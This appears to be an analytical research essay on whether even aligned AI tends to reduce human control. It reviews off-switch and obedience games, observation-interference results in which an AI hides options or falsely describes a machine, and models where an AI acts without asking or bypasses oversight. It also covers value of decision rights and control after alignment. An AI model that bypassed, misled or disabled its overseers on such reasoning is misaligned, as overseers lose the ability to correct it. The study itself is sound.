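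Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. Few people would object to an AI limiting human control in this way. But the model treats an adult the same way if their judgement of database changes is equally unreliable, and many adults would object to that.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants makes worse choices. In simulations, this extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the value the robot produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the researchers suggested that incentives for oversight will be harder to create for more complex decisions. This partly supports Murfet's expectation that the tension grows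 with capability, although the simulations varied the number of options and not the robot's skill.

The robot in this game can also learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information about U might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. An assistant that could read a user's old messages would have such a source.

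### Orders from imperfect people

An off switch lets a human only veto an action, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human orders a particular action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The two again share a payoff. The robot estimates the human's preferences from the orders it has received, then takes the best action according to that estimate.

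"Should Robots Be Obedient?" considers a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and acts on that. It proves that the best such robot always does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Many orders together can be better evidence of what a person wants than the latest one. If a user has rejected a certain software library twenty times and then asks for it once, they may have typed the wrong name.

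In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned. Eventually it followed an order only if the order was already the best choice, so it would have taken the same action without the order. The human had then lost effective control over individual decisions, even though the robot's only goal was to do what the human wanted. When the human was less reliable, disobedience eventually brought larger gains, but the robot took longer to achieve them because it learned less from unreliable orders.

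This human still affects the result, unlike the player with the boxed-in queen, because their earlier orders taught the robot what to aim for. But the model assumes preferences never change. If the user had changed their mind about the library, the robot would treat the new request as a mistake, at least at first.

#### When the robot's model of people is wrong

A robot's model of what people care about may also leave something out. For example, a coding assistant might assume that its user wants only speed and low memory use, when the user also wants code that colleagues can maintain. It would then treat every request for simpler, slower code as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked features like this obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would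 have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and making them err towards obedience for now.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also tests a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot estimates a person's preferences by finding the ones that would make the orders it has seen most probable. If its model is correct, it should almost always agree with the person's first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how often it would have followed each one if it had come first. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This check improved results when the model was missing features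 and didn't lower them when the model was complete.

Overconfidence causes a similar problem in the off-switch game. If a robot believes that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, it will bypass a human who errs 20% of the time. It then earns 2 points on average, when waiting would have earned 4. This is a concrete version of Murfet's worry about AIs that are almost aligned. The robot has the right goal, but its mistaken estimate leads it to bypass the human who could have corrected it.

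One possible safeguard is to let a robot refuse a command but let the user override the refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), which discusses machines that deliberately refuse commands, includes a chain of command for such overrides among its conditions. The user then keeps effective control, but the robot can't prevent a mistake that the user insists on.

### Hiding options that would not work

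In both of these models, the human knows at least as much as the AI about everything relevant. In practice, an AI often knows things about the task that its user doesn't. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied when the best possible AI would interfere with what the human observes in assistance games where each side sees only part of the situation. An action counts as interference if it gives the human a less informative view than another action with otherwise identical effects.

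In the paper's main example, a user wants to install CUDA, which is software for running programs on graphics processors, and asks the computer for a list of versions. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the user's other software, though at least one is. Only the AI can see which versions are compatible. Before the list appears, the AI can remove any combination of versions, so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible actions, and only one of them hides nothing. The user then tries to install a version from the list. The user and the AI each earn 1 point if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. The AI can't send the user a message.

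If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who sees the full list has a one-in-four chance of picking it. If the AI hides the other three, the user is certain to pick it. Emmons and colleagues prove that the AI takes interfering actions in every optimal solution to this game. The user only has to pick a version from the list they see, and doesn't need to know that any are hidden.

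Every version left on the list works, so the user's choice no longer affects the result. This repeats the boxed-in queen example with an AI that is perfectly aligned by construction. It supports premise 4 more directly than the off-switch game does, because the user's choice doesn't matter even when they make the best possible use of what they can see.

It also shows that a user may lose little in this way. The AI removed only options that would have failed, and a user who knows that it hides incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, based on the AI's whole strategy and the assumption that the human knows it. By that definition, every assistance game has an optimal solution without interference. But in practice, users often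 don't know what a system filters out. Someone unaware of the filter might conclude that the newest version of CUDA was unavailable, when they could have updated their other software and used it.

#### Telling people instead

The AI hides versions only because it can't explain which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it observes, there is always an optimal solution in which it takes no interfering actions. They add that this result ignores the time and effort communication takes, and that people and AIs may sometimes misunderstand each other. So they expect interference to matter even where an AI can send text messages.

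If the AI has no private information, it never needs to interfere with a human who plays optimally. It may even have a reason to show the human more. In another example from the paper, an AI installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the user doesn't run it and earns nothing. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation and earns half a point on average. The best AI therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its failures.

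In their work on partial logs, Lang and colleagues showed that training an AI on human preferences can reward it for hiding error messages. The AI in the new example reveals error messages because it shares the user's actual payoff and the user's decision depends on them. An aligned AI can therefore have reasons to increase human influence as well as to reduce it.

### A human who judges by immediate outcomes

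An AI may also interfere to learn what someone wants. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user must choose between two machines in a computing cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made the CPU. The AI doesn't know these preferences, and it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the user.

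Suppose both machines on offer now are CPU machines. A user who picks the one they like better reveals only the weak preference about manufacturers. If the AI makes one machine look like a GPU machine, the user's choice reveals the strong preference. The first choice is worth at most 1 point and the later one is worth 10, so the AI gains by misleading the user about the first. If it instead guessed at the later choice, considering both preferences equally likely, it would earn only 5 points on average from that choice.

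The user could prevent this by treating the first choice as a code, such as picking machine 1 to mean "I prefer GPUs". This would be optimal, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible, since the user and the AI would have to agree on the code beforehand and the user would have to ignore their own preference between the machines. Letting the AI send messages to the user doesn't help, because only the user has the missing information. If both can send messages, the AI doesn't need to interfere. The user can state the preference directly, so the AI no longer has to set up a choice to discover it, and the AI can share what it knows instead of hiding options.

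The researchers assume that an AI with many decisions to make can't keep asking the user questions. Even so, one honest question about GPUs would serve the user better than a false description of a machine. The false description is much harder to defend than hiding incompatible software, because the user makes a real choice based on something untrue. The researchers avoid calling it deception, since a human who knows the AI's strategy can still work out accurate probabilities, but few users will know the strategy that well.

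### A human who errs at random

Limiting information can also help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show the user a long manual page with the exact values or a short summary that shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user is more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value between the settings looks larger.

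| What the user sees | Apparent value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

These figures use one of the researchers' values for how reliable the user is. The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary, so the AI should show the summary. The user chooses the better setting 98% of the time with the summary but about 87% with the manual, because the manual sometimes shows that little is at stake and the user then chooses less carefully. Withholding the manual makes the user's decision more accurate without taking it away, so the AI interferes without causing the loss of influence that premise 4 requires.

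#### The trade-off in a larger game

The researchers also simulated a game in which hiding things has a drawback. There are five products, each with two qualities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of the two. The human sees one quality of every product, and the AI sees the other quality of only some products. The AI can hide any number of products from the human, who then chooses from the rest. Hiding a product lets the AI use what it knows, but wastes what the human knows about that product. The best products to hide are those with the lowest values of the AI's quality, counting any value it can't see as 0.5.

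The rules determine the averages at the two extremes of human reliability. This table is for an AI that sees its quality for two of the five products.

| Products hidden | Human who chooses at random | Human who always picks the best visible product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When the human chooses at random, the AI does best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. It does best by hiding only one if the human is reliable, and the gain is small. The simulations, which ran 30,000 trials per setting, showed the same pattern at levels of reliability between these extremes. In a second set of simulations, the AI had no reason to hide anything when it had no private information, and more reason to hide products when it saw more of them.

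Of these models, this one is most like Murfet's chess game. As the human gets worse at choosing, an aligned AI leaves them fewer options. In both cases, the AI can't explain anything and the human never improves. The simulated human is a formula, and the researchers suggest testing the model with people. The human in these simulations might learn from their mistakes if the AI left them some choices, but the payoff doesn't reward that.

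### Vetoes from people who know less

Garber and colleagues model an AI with an off switch, where the human and the AI may each observe something the other doesn't. The AI then acts, waits for approval or shuts down. They assume the human is perfectly rational, so any bad veto comes from missing information.

In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Their operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only they know which. The AI has obtained some code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

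| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a user on version 1.0 can't tell whether the code will earn 3 points or crash the computer. Running it would lose a point on average, so the user refuses. A user on version 2.0 approves, which makes the average payoff (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. This is the only optimal solution, so even a perfectly aligned AI with a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without asking.

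If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without losing anything, and if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues show that an AI does not always defer more when the human learns more or when the AI knows less, although these two extremes suggest that it would.

#### More information, less deference

In a variant of the example, the user's system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The code is type A or type B, and only the AI knows which.

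| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only whether the version starts with 1 or 2, the AI should always wait. The user then approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the user can see the full version number, the AI should run code A immediately and wait only with code B. The user then approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

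The AI asks the better-informed user about only half the cases because their knowledge allows a better division of labour. The user decides about code B, where a mistake would do the most damage. They can now approve it on version 1.1, where it is useful, and still block it on version 1.0, where it is disastrous. If they followed the same rule with code A, they would block a gain on version 1.0 and allow a loss on version 1.1, so the AI does better by acting alone.

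An AI can also defer less when it knows less, so making it more ignorant is not a reliable way to make it defer. In the researchers' example, an assistant that fixes bugs can tell whether a program has few, some or many of them, but doesn't know whether its user is a novice or an expert. It should ask before fixing the bugs unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should go ahead in both cases and ask only when there are few.

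#### One extra message

Limited communication can also reduce deference. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, the AI faces one of three situations. Two are rare, with probability p each, and the third is common. With no messages, the AI should always defer. If it can send one of two messages, it should tell the human which rare situation has come up and then defer, but act alone in the common one. If p is 1%, deference falls from 100% of cases to 2%. With three messages, the AI can report every situation and can once again defer in all of them.

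The average payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25. The small channel helps the pair do better, but they benefit most from it when the AI handles the common case alone. Better explanation therefore does not always remove the push in premise 3. A brief explanation may help a reviewer with a few difficult cases while giving the AI a reason to take over the rest. Full communication removes that reason, but few reviewers have time for it.

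Most of these optimal solutions seem to require the human to reason about why the AI is asking, since a request for approval hints at what the AI has seen. But Garber and colleagues find that deference can still fall in these unexpected ways even when the human ignores the hint. Such a human can also do worse with more information. In one example, their average payoff is 1/2 with a rough description of the situation and 1/3 with an exact one. The AI would then have a reason to give them the rough description, much as Emmons and colleagues' AI has a reason to show the short summary.

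The researchers built all of these examples to prove that such cases exist. The examples don't show how common the cases are, and Garber and colleagues ask whether they arise often in the real world. The games last for a single round, so nobody learns from the result.

### What the shared payoff counts

In the off-switch games, the payoff depends only on what happens, so an action is worth the same whether the person approved it or the AI took it without asking. A person who would accept a slightly worse result to make the choice themselves therefore cannot express that preference, and an AI that bypasses them does nothing wrong by the model's standards.

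The first example can easily include such a value. If the human gains v points from having the decision, waiting is better when e is below 1 − p + v/10. With p = 0.95 and v = 2, the robot should wait for anyone who errs less than 25% of the time, compared with 5% when v is zero. So the model can represent an AI that leaves people a say because having one is valuable in itself, but v has to be set or estimated, and the human's approvals and vetoes give little evidence of its size.

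Garber and colleagues suggest reading the shared payoff as the function closest to what the human acts to maximise, but acknowledge that this may not capture everything the human prefers. An AI that avoids shutdown to increase this payoff could be acting against the human's wishes while playing the game perfectly. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for an AI aligned with people's preferences about results, as long as the people it serves make mistakes or lack information that it can't easily give them. The games can't show whether the premise holds for an AI that also gives proper weight to people's wish to decide for themselves.

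## Whether the wish to stay in control is part of what an aligned AI serves

In the first comment on *The Queen's Dilemma*, Oxford doctoral student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts (posting as mfar) objects that the human "wants to play, not just to win". This is the main objection to premise 4, because it challenges the idea that an AI could be fully aligned and still take away influence that people want to keep.

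### Two ways to count a say

According to Farrugia-Roberts, a truly aligned AI could handle the human's wish for control in two ways. It could give up some winning to leave the human some control. Or, if "winning" can include that wish, it could play to win above all else, and nobody should mind, because winning would already include as much control as the human wants.

Suppose Black wins 90% of games with the queen boxed in and 84% with the queen free, and the human values a free queen as much as ten extra percentage points of winning chance. Leaving the queen free scores 94 and boxing it in scores 90, so an aligned AI leaves the queen free. We can describe this as giving up six points of winning chance or as winning by a broader standard, but the AI plays the same moves either way.

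The objection is right that an aligned AI must count the human's wish for a say, but the human may still lose their influence. If the human plays so badly that a free queen lowers the winning chance to 60%, the total is 70 with the queen free and 90 with it boxed in, so the aligned AI boxes it in. Premise 4 can therefore still describe what happens when the gap in ability is wide. But the human has less to complain about, because the AI has made the same trade-off they would have made.

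The right trade-off depends on why someone is playing. People who play a board game with their family usually try to win because trying is fun, and a partner who wins for them spoils that fun. Someone playing for prize money might be glad of the help. The right trade-off for a coding assistant likewise differs between a student who wants to learn and an engineer who wants to end an outage.

Farrugia-Roberts also considers an AI that is not perfectly aligned and cares only about winning. The human could threaten to make bad moves unless the AI gave them more control. The AI would then have to negotiate or make sure that the queen had no bad moves, perhaps no moves at all. He expects the second option to weaken Black considerably, since Black would in effect be playing without its queen, so the AI might let the human play sometimes. But the threat works only while the queen can do damage, so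 an AI that foresaw it would have a reason to restrict the queen's moves early.

### An AI that measures out control

Murfet traced his doubt about counting agency as part of winning to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Part of him still thought this must be possible. If his sense of agency is a fact about the world, someone could in principle measure it by monitoring his brain, and he could then tell the machine how to weigh that measurement against the score. The machine would give him "the precise amount of leeway that lets me screw up the game just right". He saw no fundamental problem with this, though other parts of the metaphor interested him more.

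The table shows how that might work, with invented numbers.

| Queen | Chance of winning | Value of the say | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 84 | 10 | 94 |
| Partly restricted | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Boxed in | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The AI partly restricts the queen, which is the best result by the human's standards. If it underestimates the value of having a say and uses 2 and 1.4 instead of 10 and 7, the totals become 86, 89.4 and 90, so it boxes the queen in. The human might not be able to tell this mistake from a correct calculation.

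The human in this example also cannot decide how much say they get. Another reader of the post suggested that restricting human agency might be fine, or even good on balance. Murfet asked whether it would still be fine if people had little control over where the restrictions fell and how far they went. The same question applies to his own picture of exact leeway. A designer could let the human set the trade-off and change it later, but the AI would also have to leave that setting alone.

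Measuring the *sense* of agency creates a separate problem, because people can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems could learn to exploit this and leave people with a false sense that they still cause what happens. A player who believed their queen moves were deciding the game would score well on Murfet's brain measurement even if those moves had no effect on the result. An objective that protects effective control therefore has to measure whether the result depends on what the person does.

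### Sen on agency and rights

Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, distinguish a person's well-being, which is how well their own life is going, from their agency. Agency concerns the goals and values they have reason to pursue, whether or not these improve their own life. An engineer who spends her weekends fixing a charity's software may be more tired and less happy for it. An AI that served only her well-being would tell her to rest, even though she is achieving something she cares about.

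So an aligned AI can't take well-being as its whole objective, because a single measure of how well someone's life is going leaves out their agency. The distinction between well-being and agency still allows an objective that includes both.

Sen also separates control over a decision from what he calls effective power, which people have when things turn out as they would have chosen, whoever decides. If doctors treat an unconscious patient as the patient would have wished, the patient has effective power but no control over the treatment. A human whose AI partner wins with the queen boxed in is in a similar position, so an AI could give people full effective power and still do what Murfet fears.

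In a later article, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen showed how a preference can depend on who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it themselves. The guest sits in the same chair either way, so a ranking of chairs can't express this preference. Sen therefore ranks outcomes together with how they came about. An AI's objective could likewise assign a higher value to "Black wins after the human's queen move decided the game" than to "Black wins".

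#### Rights against unanimous preference

Sen's 1970 theorem, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, looks like a bigger obstacle. His example involves two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. Either the first person reads it, the second does, or nobody does. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second person enjoy it. The second would most like the prude to read it, since it might do him good, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

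Now suppose each of them has a minimal right to decide whether he reads the book himself or nobody does. The prude's right makes "nobody reads it" better than "the prude reads it". The second person's right makes "the second person reads it" better than "nobody reads it". But both would rather the prude read it than the second person. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others, so no choice respects both rights and the unanimous preference. Sen proved that such conflicts can arise under any rule that must work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous ones, and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

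The theorem rules out a combination of absolute requirements, but an objective can give each of them a limited weight. The next table gives each person 2 points for his favourite outcome, 1 for the next and 0 for the last, then subtracts 3 points if the outcome overrides someone's right. This example assumes that two people's scores can be added, which Sen's proof doesn't need to assume.

| Who reads the book | Prude | Second person | Total | Total after the penalty |
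|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The second person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Without the penalty, the prude reads the book against his will. With it, the second person reads the book, although both people would rather the prude read it. An AI can maximise the total with or without the penalty, so neither the theorem nor the Dewey Lectures show that agency can't be part of an objective. Designers could also treat the rights as fixed rules and accept that the AI will sometimes choose something that everyone likes less. The theorem shows that when an AI serves several people, protecting each person's say can leave all of them with a result they like less. Murfet's game has only one human, so this conflict doesn't arise.

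### What people will pay for control

If an aligned AI should weigh people's wish for a say against results, it needs some idea of how strong that wish is. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) measured it in a laboratory game. One player could keep the right to make a decision about a joint project or hand it to another player. The first player stated the minimum effort the second would have to put in for a handover to be acceptable. At that level of effort, the first player should find keeping the decision and giving it away equally attractive.

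Keeping the decision or handing it over each amounts to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. In a later part of the experiment, the researchers asked the same participants how much guaranteed money each gamble was worth to them, this time with no decision to keep or give away. If the participants had cared only about the money, they would have valued the two gambles equally. On average, they valued the gamble from handing over the decision about 17% more, so they had been asking for extra money to give up control.

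This is good evidence that most people place some value on having a say. But it would be a mistake to build the 17% figure into an AI, because the participants were giving up control to another person, over small stakes, in a game with no meaning outside the laboratory. Someone might ask for much more to give up a medical decision and nothing to give up naming temporary files.

#### What a say costs in results

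Experiments on teams of people and AI give some idea of the other side of the trade-off. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

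Murfet's argument depends on the second pattern, since the human he describes is much weaker than the AI. The pattern doesn't show that people always worsen a better AI's results, because the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and the combinations did better at creating content. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems tested were far weaker and less able to explain themselves than those of 2026.

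Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss with a large language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors evidently ignored or misused much of what the model could have told them. The researchers did not test whether training the doctors to use GPT-4 would have closed the gap, and the cases were written summaries, so the doctors did not have to examine patients.

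In all these studies, the people made the result worse, but the AI did nothing to reduce their influence. The studies support the claim that giving people a say can lead to large losses (premise 2), and they show why an AI that cared only about results would want to limit that say. We can't compare these losses directly with Bartling and colleagues' 17%, because the losses are differences in performance and the 17% is an amount of money.

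#### What users of AI agents do

Data from real users give mixed evidence about how much control people want. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which suggests that they place little value on deciding each action. In measurements that Anthropic published in 2026 and Casper and colleagues cite, new users let the assistant approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the assistant also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%.

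Users interrupt the AI and reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they want to choose the direction and step in when something looks wrong. An AI that looked only at approvals would conclude that users barely care about having a say, but a user may hardly ever refuse and still be angry to lose the right to do so.

### Rewarding people's power to reach their goals

Researchers have tried to avoid estimating how much people want a say by making people's power the AI's objective. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to increase how much a person's actions influence later states of the world, so it doesn't need to work out what the person wants. They measured this influence as mutual information, which is how much knowing the person's action helps to predict what happens later. In a small grid world and a simplified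 version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, the method helped simulated people more than earlier methods of the same kind.

Mutual information depends on how people choose, as well as on what they could choose. A user who approves 97% of prompts conveys at most 0.19 bits per decision, compared with at most one bit for a user who approves half. An assistant rewarded only for mutual information could raise it by proposing worse actions, so that the user refused more of them. The measure also treats all differences between states alike, whether or not the person cares about them.

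Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, let V(s, g) be the chance that they would achieve it from situation s if they tried, allowing for their limited skill and knowledge. The person's power in that situation is

power(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is greater than 1, so that reaching one goal for certain counts for more than an even chance of reaching either of two. An AI using their full objective adds up power over time and across people, with extra weight for those who have least. It only softly maximises the total, meaning that it prefers better actions without always insisting on the best one.

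Suppose a user might want any of four designs for a program, and ζ is 2. An assistant that reliably builds whichever design the user asks for gives them log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. An assistant that always builds the design it thinks best gives them log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An assistant that leaves the user to work alone, with a 50% chance of success at each design, also gives them 0 bits, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. The user's power therefore depends on useful help as well as choice, and an AI can't satisfy the formula simply by stepping back.

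In Murfet's game, the AI's choice depends on which goals the designer includes. If winning is the only goal, the sum is 0.9² = 0.81 with the queen boxed in and 0.84² = 0.71 with the queen free, so the AI boxes the queen in. If the designer also includes losing on purpose, and the human can do that half the time with a free queen but never with a boxed-in one, the free queen's sum rises to 0.71 + 0.5² = 0.96. The AI then leaves the queen free, but only to preserve the human's ability to lose on purpose, which the human never wanted.

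An AI with this objective may also resist choices that close off options. If a user wants to delete their old messages for good, the deletion removes some of their later options, and the formula counts that as a loss. But the user may want the deletion because it is permanent. Designers would have to add a goal such as "these messages no longer exist" and think of many other such goals in advance. The AI also needs a good model of what people can achieve, and that model is hard to check for long-term goals.

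### When the AI changes what people want

Including people's wish for control in an AI's objective works only if the AI does not influence that wish. Mitelut and colleagues argue that it does, because an AI's behaviour shapes the intentions by which people later judge it. They criticise the standard picture of alignment for treating those intentions as fixed targets for the AI to match. An assistant that recommends actions may gradually drop some options from consideration, until the user's choices settle on a few.

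They claim that AI systems aligned with human intent will tend to take away people's agency, meaning their power to control their present and future goals. An AI that has to satisfy people's preferences can change either the world or the preferences, and they think changing the preferences will eventually be simpler. People could lose agency this way even if the AI doesn't seek power or intend that loss.

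To test this, Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who took advice from truthful AI systems that never coerced them. The systems used temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of an action from the results that follow it. Even random biases in the advice could grow and reduce people's agency. When the AI could also affect people's values, their goals changed drastically even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. The researchers suggest hard-coded limits on how far an AI may influence people's values.

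This is a direct reply to the second of Farrugia-Roberts's two options. In the off-switch example, a robot that is 95% sure an action is good waits for a person who errs less than 25% of the time if having the decision is worth two points to that person. Suppose a user errs 10% of the time, so the robot waits. After years of good recommendations, the user stops caring about such decisions, and the value of having them falls from two points to zero. The threshold then drops to 5%, so the robot acts alone, and the user loses the decision even though the robot followed their wishes at every step.

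Whether this is harmful depends on why the user stopped caring. People often learn from experience that a decision isn't worth their time, and a limit on the AI's influence would block some of that learning too. The change is more worrying if the AI's own recommendations caused it and the user would have rejected it beforehand. An objective based only on the user's current wishes can't distinguish the two cases.

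Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the objection that following people's intentions already includes preserving their agency. They answer that preserving agency must be a separate and primary goal, because people's agency should not depend on what they intend, even in the long term. They accept that protecting it may reduce economic benefits. Such a goal would stop the robot in the example from taking over just because the user had lost interest.

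Their simple simulations can show that agency loss is possible under ideal conditions, but cannot establish their conclusion that every intent-aligned AI tends towards it. They are also concerned with superhuman AI and explicitly leave aside the problem of making today's language models helpful. They argue that AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge how actions will affect human agency, since people will not be able to predict the effects. This remedy is awkward because people would then have to rely on an AI to tell them how much control they still had.

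They also seem mistaken in suggesting that an AI pre-empts human agency once it can predict people's choices well enough, for example with an accuracy above 30%. Prediction threatens effective control only if the AI acts on its guess and a different choice would no longer change the result. A waiter who correctly guesses a regular customer's order takes no control away from the customer, as long as he would have brought something else if asked.

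### Control after alignment

The commenter on *The Queen's Dilemma* who asked about control after complete alignment thought that people should keep control until they are reasonably sure the AI is aligned, but that a world run indefinitely by comparatively unintelligent humans may not be best. The commenter quoted a podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who didn't want people to discard humanity and start over with machines. He hoped for a long period in which people could live with the technology and work out what they wanted. He also thought it would not be good to create a world with a billion humans and a trillion AI "slaves who would prefer revolt".

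Murfet treats control as insurance, answering that complete alignment is probably impossible to verify. Suppose keeping control reduces the value of an AI's work by 1 point out of 100, and a misaligned AI outside human control would destroy all 100. Control is then worth keeping as long as the chance of misalignment is above 1%. If people could become 99.9% sure the AI was aligned, they would be giving up 1 point to avoid an average loss of 0.1. So uncertainty doesn't by itself justify permanent control, and the commenter's standard of being "reasonably sure" could be enough.

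The standard of evidence has to rise with the stakes. Handing over control can't be undone and affects everything that comes later, so the possible loss might be 10,000 points. In that case, people should keep control until the chance of misalignment is below 0.01%, which present methods probably can't establish. Much weaker evidence would be enough for a reversible decision about one database.

Even if an AI were proven to be aligned, people would still have a reason to keep control, because Bartling and colleagues found that people value making decisions for its own sake. Farrugia-Roberts argued that an aligned AI that gave this proper weight would let people keep the decisions they cared about. They would no longer need control as insurance against misalignment, but they might keep some anyway and accept slightly worse results.

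Keeping control also protects people only if intervening works. If they could stop a misaligned AI only one time in five, the 1-point loss in the first example is worth accepting only while the chance of misalignment is above 5%, instead of 1%. Any pressure that makes people's control less effective, while leaving it formally in place, therefore makes control look less worth keeping, even though the AI is no safer.

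## Whether more oversight makes the effect stronger

Murfet gives no mechanism for premise 5, the claim that more intervention strengthens the effect. He came closest in his review of Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), an essay that had influenced his own. He suggested that our efforts at alignment and control are themselves patterns in the world that could encourage an AI to misbehave, and that control systems can look like "errors", which the AI is motivated to correct.

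The premise could be true in several ways, and each would need different evidence.

Interventions could teach an AI what mistakes people make. If a reviewer wrongly refuses ten database changes, a coding assistant sees ten examples of poor judgement and might then arrange its work so that the reviewer has less to decide. To test this, researchers could train two assistants to the same level of skill, give one many more human corrections, and measure how much new reviewers' decisions affect each assistant's results.

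Stricter rules could make oversight interfere more with the AI's task, so the AI would gain more by weakening that oversight. To test this, researchers could keep the AI and the task the same, vary how strict the rules are, and record how much influence the overseer has left.

The escalation could also come from people, who might notice that they are losing influence and add checks that reduce it further. A study supporting this would have to follow real teams over time and find that people intervene more after losing influence, and that the extra interventions reduce their influence further.

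Nobody seems to have run any of these tests. Teaching the AI and tightening its rules both concern how the AI responds to people. The effect reinforces itself only if people also respond to the AI by intervening more.

### A simple feedback model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose each unit of intervention reduces people's effective control by an amount a, after allowing for any control it restores. People respond to each unit of lost control with b further units of intervention. Each unit of intervention then calls forth g = a × b further units, and each of those calls forth g more. If g is between 0 and 1, the total is

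1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The total is twice the original intervention if g is 0.5 and ten times the original if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. But g can be negative, because an intervention that works reduces the need for later ones. If g is −0.5, the total is two thirds of the original.

In practice, g would change over time. Reviewers have limited hours and an AI can learn only so much about them, so the growth would eventually stop even if g started above 1, but people might have lost most of their effective control by then.

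The dispute over premise 5 is therefore about the size of g. Murfet's claim that interventions tend to enhance the effect requires only that g is above zero. He also suggests that there may be no lasting balance between capability and control. Feedback alone would prevent a lasting balance only if g stayed at 1 or more for long enough.

People can also lose control steadily without any feedback. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a series of occasions on which oversight could fail and control would be lost for good. If the chance of failure is 10% each time, the chance that people are still in control falls below one half by the seventh occasion. In this example g is zero, so a record of declining control alone would not establish premise 5.

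### What corrections teach and what rules cost

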